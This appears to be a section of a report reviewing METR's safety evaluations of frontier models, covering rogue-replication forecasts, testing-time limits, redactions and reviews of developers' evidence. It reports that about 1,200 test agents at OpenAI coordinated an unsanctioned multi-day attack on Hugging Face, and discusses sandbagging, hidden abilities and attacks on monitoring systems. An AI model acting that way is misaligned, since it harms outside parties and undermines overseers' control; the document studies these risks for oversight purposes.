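METR thought agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but found that they could not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation or protect one from a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. This supports METR's view that rogue replication, which requires holding on to resources against opposition, was still out of reach.

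METR had excluded most sabotage inside AI companies from its verdict, so its November forecast could be correct about replication while another route to losing control became more plausible. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### What the Hugging Face incident implies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days. According to a summary by Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents were involved in the unsanctioned coordination.

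The attack supports METR's reason for looking beyond released models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that it happened during safety testing, so some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during the tests that are supposed to come before release.

It also weakens a premise of the November verdict. METR had treated benchmark scores as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in practice, because agents that did well on programming tasks had failed at simple real-world jobs involving vending machines and parties. In July, agents kept up a complicated operation for days against a real company outside the test. The earlier failures had been a poor guide to this kind of work.

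METR's own findings from the spring suggest why. Agents did best on tasks where they could easily check their progress, such as finding security weaknesses. An agent can often tell at once whether an attempt to get into a system has worked, but it may take weeks to learn that it has misjudged a customer. The claim that agents do worse in real settings may therefore still hold for much business and social work, but it is unreliable for cyberattacks. This exception matters for METR's verdict because cybercrime is one way a replicating system might pay for itself.

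The number of agents also complicates the projection. A time horizon describes one agent's chance of completing one task. When agents share what they have found, none of them has to complete the whole operation, and one agent's discovery can save the others from repeating its failures. Twelve hundred agents, each with a horizon of several hours, might together manage something that would take a person much longer than that. METR's calculation doesn't account for this effect, and METR's argument that replication requires great reliability is weaker for a group whose members can replace one another.

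The incident does not show that the agents could replicate. OpenAI was already running them, so they did not have to earn money, rent machines or install themselves elsewhere. It also happened about two months after the period covered by the November forecast, by which time OpenAI may have had considerably stronger models, and we can't tell from one successful attack how often agents would fail at others. METR therefore doesn't need to revise its projection of the time horizon. But it can no longer assume that an agent's real-world abilities will be lower than its benchmark results, at least for cyberattacks, so a 20-hour limit leaves a smaller safety margin than it appeared to in November 2025.

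## Access, testing time and independence

METR's forecast of OpenAI's progress relied partly on confidential information that readers can't check. Its other conclusions also depended on which version of a model METR could test, how long it had, and how much it could learn about the model's training. METR produced its DeepSeek reports without the company's involvement, so they show how much an outsider can find out.

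### Testing without the developer

METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and tested V3 and R1 on another company's servers. DeepSeek had published the weights, so METR didn't need permission and had no release date to meet. Other researchers could test the same models and compare their results. METR could also publish what it liked, including a selection of transcripts.

METR could check one of DeepSeek's own results without the company's help. V3 had scored well on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, possibly because the questions had leaked into its training data. To test this, METR had o1 reword the questions and obtained 18 more that GPQA's creators had kept private. V3 did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the private ones, so METR thought memorisation was unlikely to explain the score. The private questions are weak evidence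 by themselves, since a 10% difference on 18 questions is only one or two questions.

METR could learn much less about how DeepSeek had trained the models. It had nobody to ask whether there was a better way to run them, or whether training had taught them to hide an ability. METR also published its reports after the models were released. By then anyone could have downloaded the weights, so DeepSeek could no longer have contained a dangerous model by withdrawing it.

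### Testing before release

A developer can give METR a model earlier, but it may not be the version the public gets. METR's two-hour result for o1 came from an earlier checkpoint. METR did not test the released o1 or o1 pro, which uses more computing power on each answer. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also tested a pre-release o1 and warned that an updated version might produce different findings. If OpenAI improved the model after METR's tests, METR's score is too low for the version people used.

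The same problem affected o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI says it gave outside testers early checkpoints and the final release candidates, but it describes METR's evaluation as covering earlier checkpoints.

Testing time was also short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists published figures on how long outsiders had to test each model. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but the list quotes the original reports.

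| Models | METR's testing time | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview | 12 days and 6 days | Testing ended three days before release |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | METR did most of the work in a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI and METR give different figures |
| GPT-5 | Three weeks | First access four weeks before release |
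| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks | First access 15 days before release |

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR first had access to GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before the model's release, but gave OpenAI its preliminary results after about 16. None of the other periods in the table reached 20 working days.

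Very short access can prevent a tester from reaching any conclusion. miclchen gives the example of Apollo Research, which received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before Anthropic released the model in February 2026. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

### The dispute over o3

In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that METR, an OpenAI partner, said it had tested o3 only briefly. TechCrunch treated this as a sign that OpenAI had given METR little time. OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

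OpenAI and METR also disagree about how long the work took. OpenAI says 15 days, while METR says three weeks, a figure The Decoder repeats. Both could be right if OpenAI counted working days, or if METR included time spent on analysis after the tests.

OpenAI's reply concerned its safety standards in general. It didn't answer METR's narrower point that more elicitation would probably have raised o3's scores.

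METR's later measurement suggests that the short testing time did not cause a large error in its estimate of o3's time horizon. When METR measured o3 again in January 2026, without a release date to meet, the estimate rose by about half an hour and stayed well within the original confidence interval. But METR did not use the new measurement to test for sandbagging, one of the gaps it had identified in the original assessment.

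Factors other than testing time could also strengthen a verdict. METR had less time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than for GPT-5 but reached a similar conclusion, largely because it could reuse the earlier argument. For GPT-5, OpenAI had shared more information than before, including the model's reasoning and answers to METR's questions about its training. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Barnes says this greater access and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than those METR had done of past models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that extending the approach to rapidly improving models will take considerable work.

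### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a detailed timetable for November 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR gets access to that checkpoint's reasoning traces and sends OpenAI its questions |
| 7 November | METR gets a second checkpoint, also with reasoning traces |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
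| 11 November | METR learns that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 November | METR publishes its report |

METR repeated the tests after the notice about the bug, and the report's results date from then except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint. METR had only two days to collect new results before it sent OpenAI the preliminary version. The report doesn't describe the bug or how much the results changed, so readers can't tell how serious the problem was.

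Some of the supporting evidence still came from the early checkpoint. It produced 11 of the 31 RE-Bench transcripts that METR searched for sandbagging, and three of the five attempts at each of the two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours. The checkpoint's results are weaker evidence about the released model, although both versions failed every attempt at the projects.

OpenAI gave METR access to reasoning traces without "zero data retention", an arrangement in which a company keeps no record of what a customer sends. This may have limited METR's search for sandbagging. METR examined reasoning only on RE-Bench and two separate sets of scenarios, not on its main HCAST tasks. It doesn't say why, but it may have wanted to protect its tasks, most of which it keeps private so that developers won't train on them, even by accident. METR hopes to examine reasoning across all its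 main tests in future.

### Confidentiality and OpenAI's approval

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided it with access and tokens, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. These rules remove the most direct financial reason to please a developer, but METR still needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

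METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not approve METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

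However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the report as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It had also called its 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and not audits. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed the same terms and repeated the warning.

OpenAI's right to block a conclusion matters even if the company never uses it. If alarming reports are less likely to appear than reassuring ones, a series of reassuring reports is weaker evidence of safety. Public access partly protects against this, because once a model is released, METR can publish any finding that depends only on that access. OpenAI could therefore hide a very long time horizon only briefly. It could more easily withhold a finding based on reasoning traces or its answers to METR's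 questions, and METR's low-risk verdicts in 2025 relied on both.

OpenAI's review removed some of this evidence from the GPT-5 report. Lucas Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed the redactions: details and exact wording from the list of developer assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions, but outsiders would need the first two to judge those conclusions for themselves.

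A developer can also influence a report without using any legal right. In its 2026 assessment of internal models at four companies, METR says its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. This account covers only the 2026 exercise, but METR had the same need for good relationships when it wrote the earlier partnership reports.

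Developers have reasons to be careful about what they share. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. But attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

### Checking the developer's own evidence

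METR does not think longer tests of finished models would be enough, because some dangers arise before an outside tester sees a model. In January 2025, it criticised the reliance on closed-door tests by a few selected organisations. It wanted developers to disclose any dangerous capabilities they found and how they decide whether to build more powerful models. It also called for independent experts to examine developers' precautions, and for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

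A month later, in its report on GPT-4.5, METR proposed that outsiders verify the results of developers' internal tests. A developer can test a model throughout its training and try versions without safeguards, whereas METR had seven days with one checkpoint. A reviewer could spend those days checking the developer's existing evidence for mistakes. This would also save money. Axios reported in July 2026 that rising computing costs and the pace of development were straining outside testers. However, the developer would still choose which tests to run and which results to show, and a reviewer may not notice what is missing.

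In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and of OpenAI's response. Five days later it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR had more access for this review than for any of its previous evaluations, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

METR examined sabotage using detailed evidence from inside a company a few weeks before it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which helps explain why it left the subject out of that assessment.

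METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. The review also discusses the redactions in the public version, so readers have an outsider's view of what Anthropic withheld. But METR published it five weeks after Anthropic released the model.

METR lists further reviews, dated between May and November 2026, of what Anthropic's risk reports say about automated research and about misalignment in high-stakes settings. It has also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. A later three-week exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of Redwood Research, also found some. Such attacks can reveal weaknesses that a developer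 doesn't know about and so couldn't report.

In its 2026 assessment of four companies, METR combined the two approaches by testing internal models and reviewing evidence that the companies had not published. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's posts. They therefore had less power over the text than OpenAI had over the 2025 reports, though they could still withhold evidence that readers would need.

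METR continues to test models before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final checkpoint, the model's reasoning, a "railfree" version and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. With o1, it had to rely on an earlier checkpoint. METR now also wants to examine with developers whether training may hide evidence of misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the companies' own research.

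<!-- Editor's note: OpenAI's reply to the TechCrunch report and METR's GPT-4.5 proposal rest on the section brief and general knowledge, because neither original page was supplied here. Check both before publication. METR's update list carries entries dated after 7 October 2026; they are given as listed. -->
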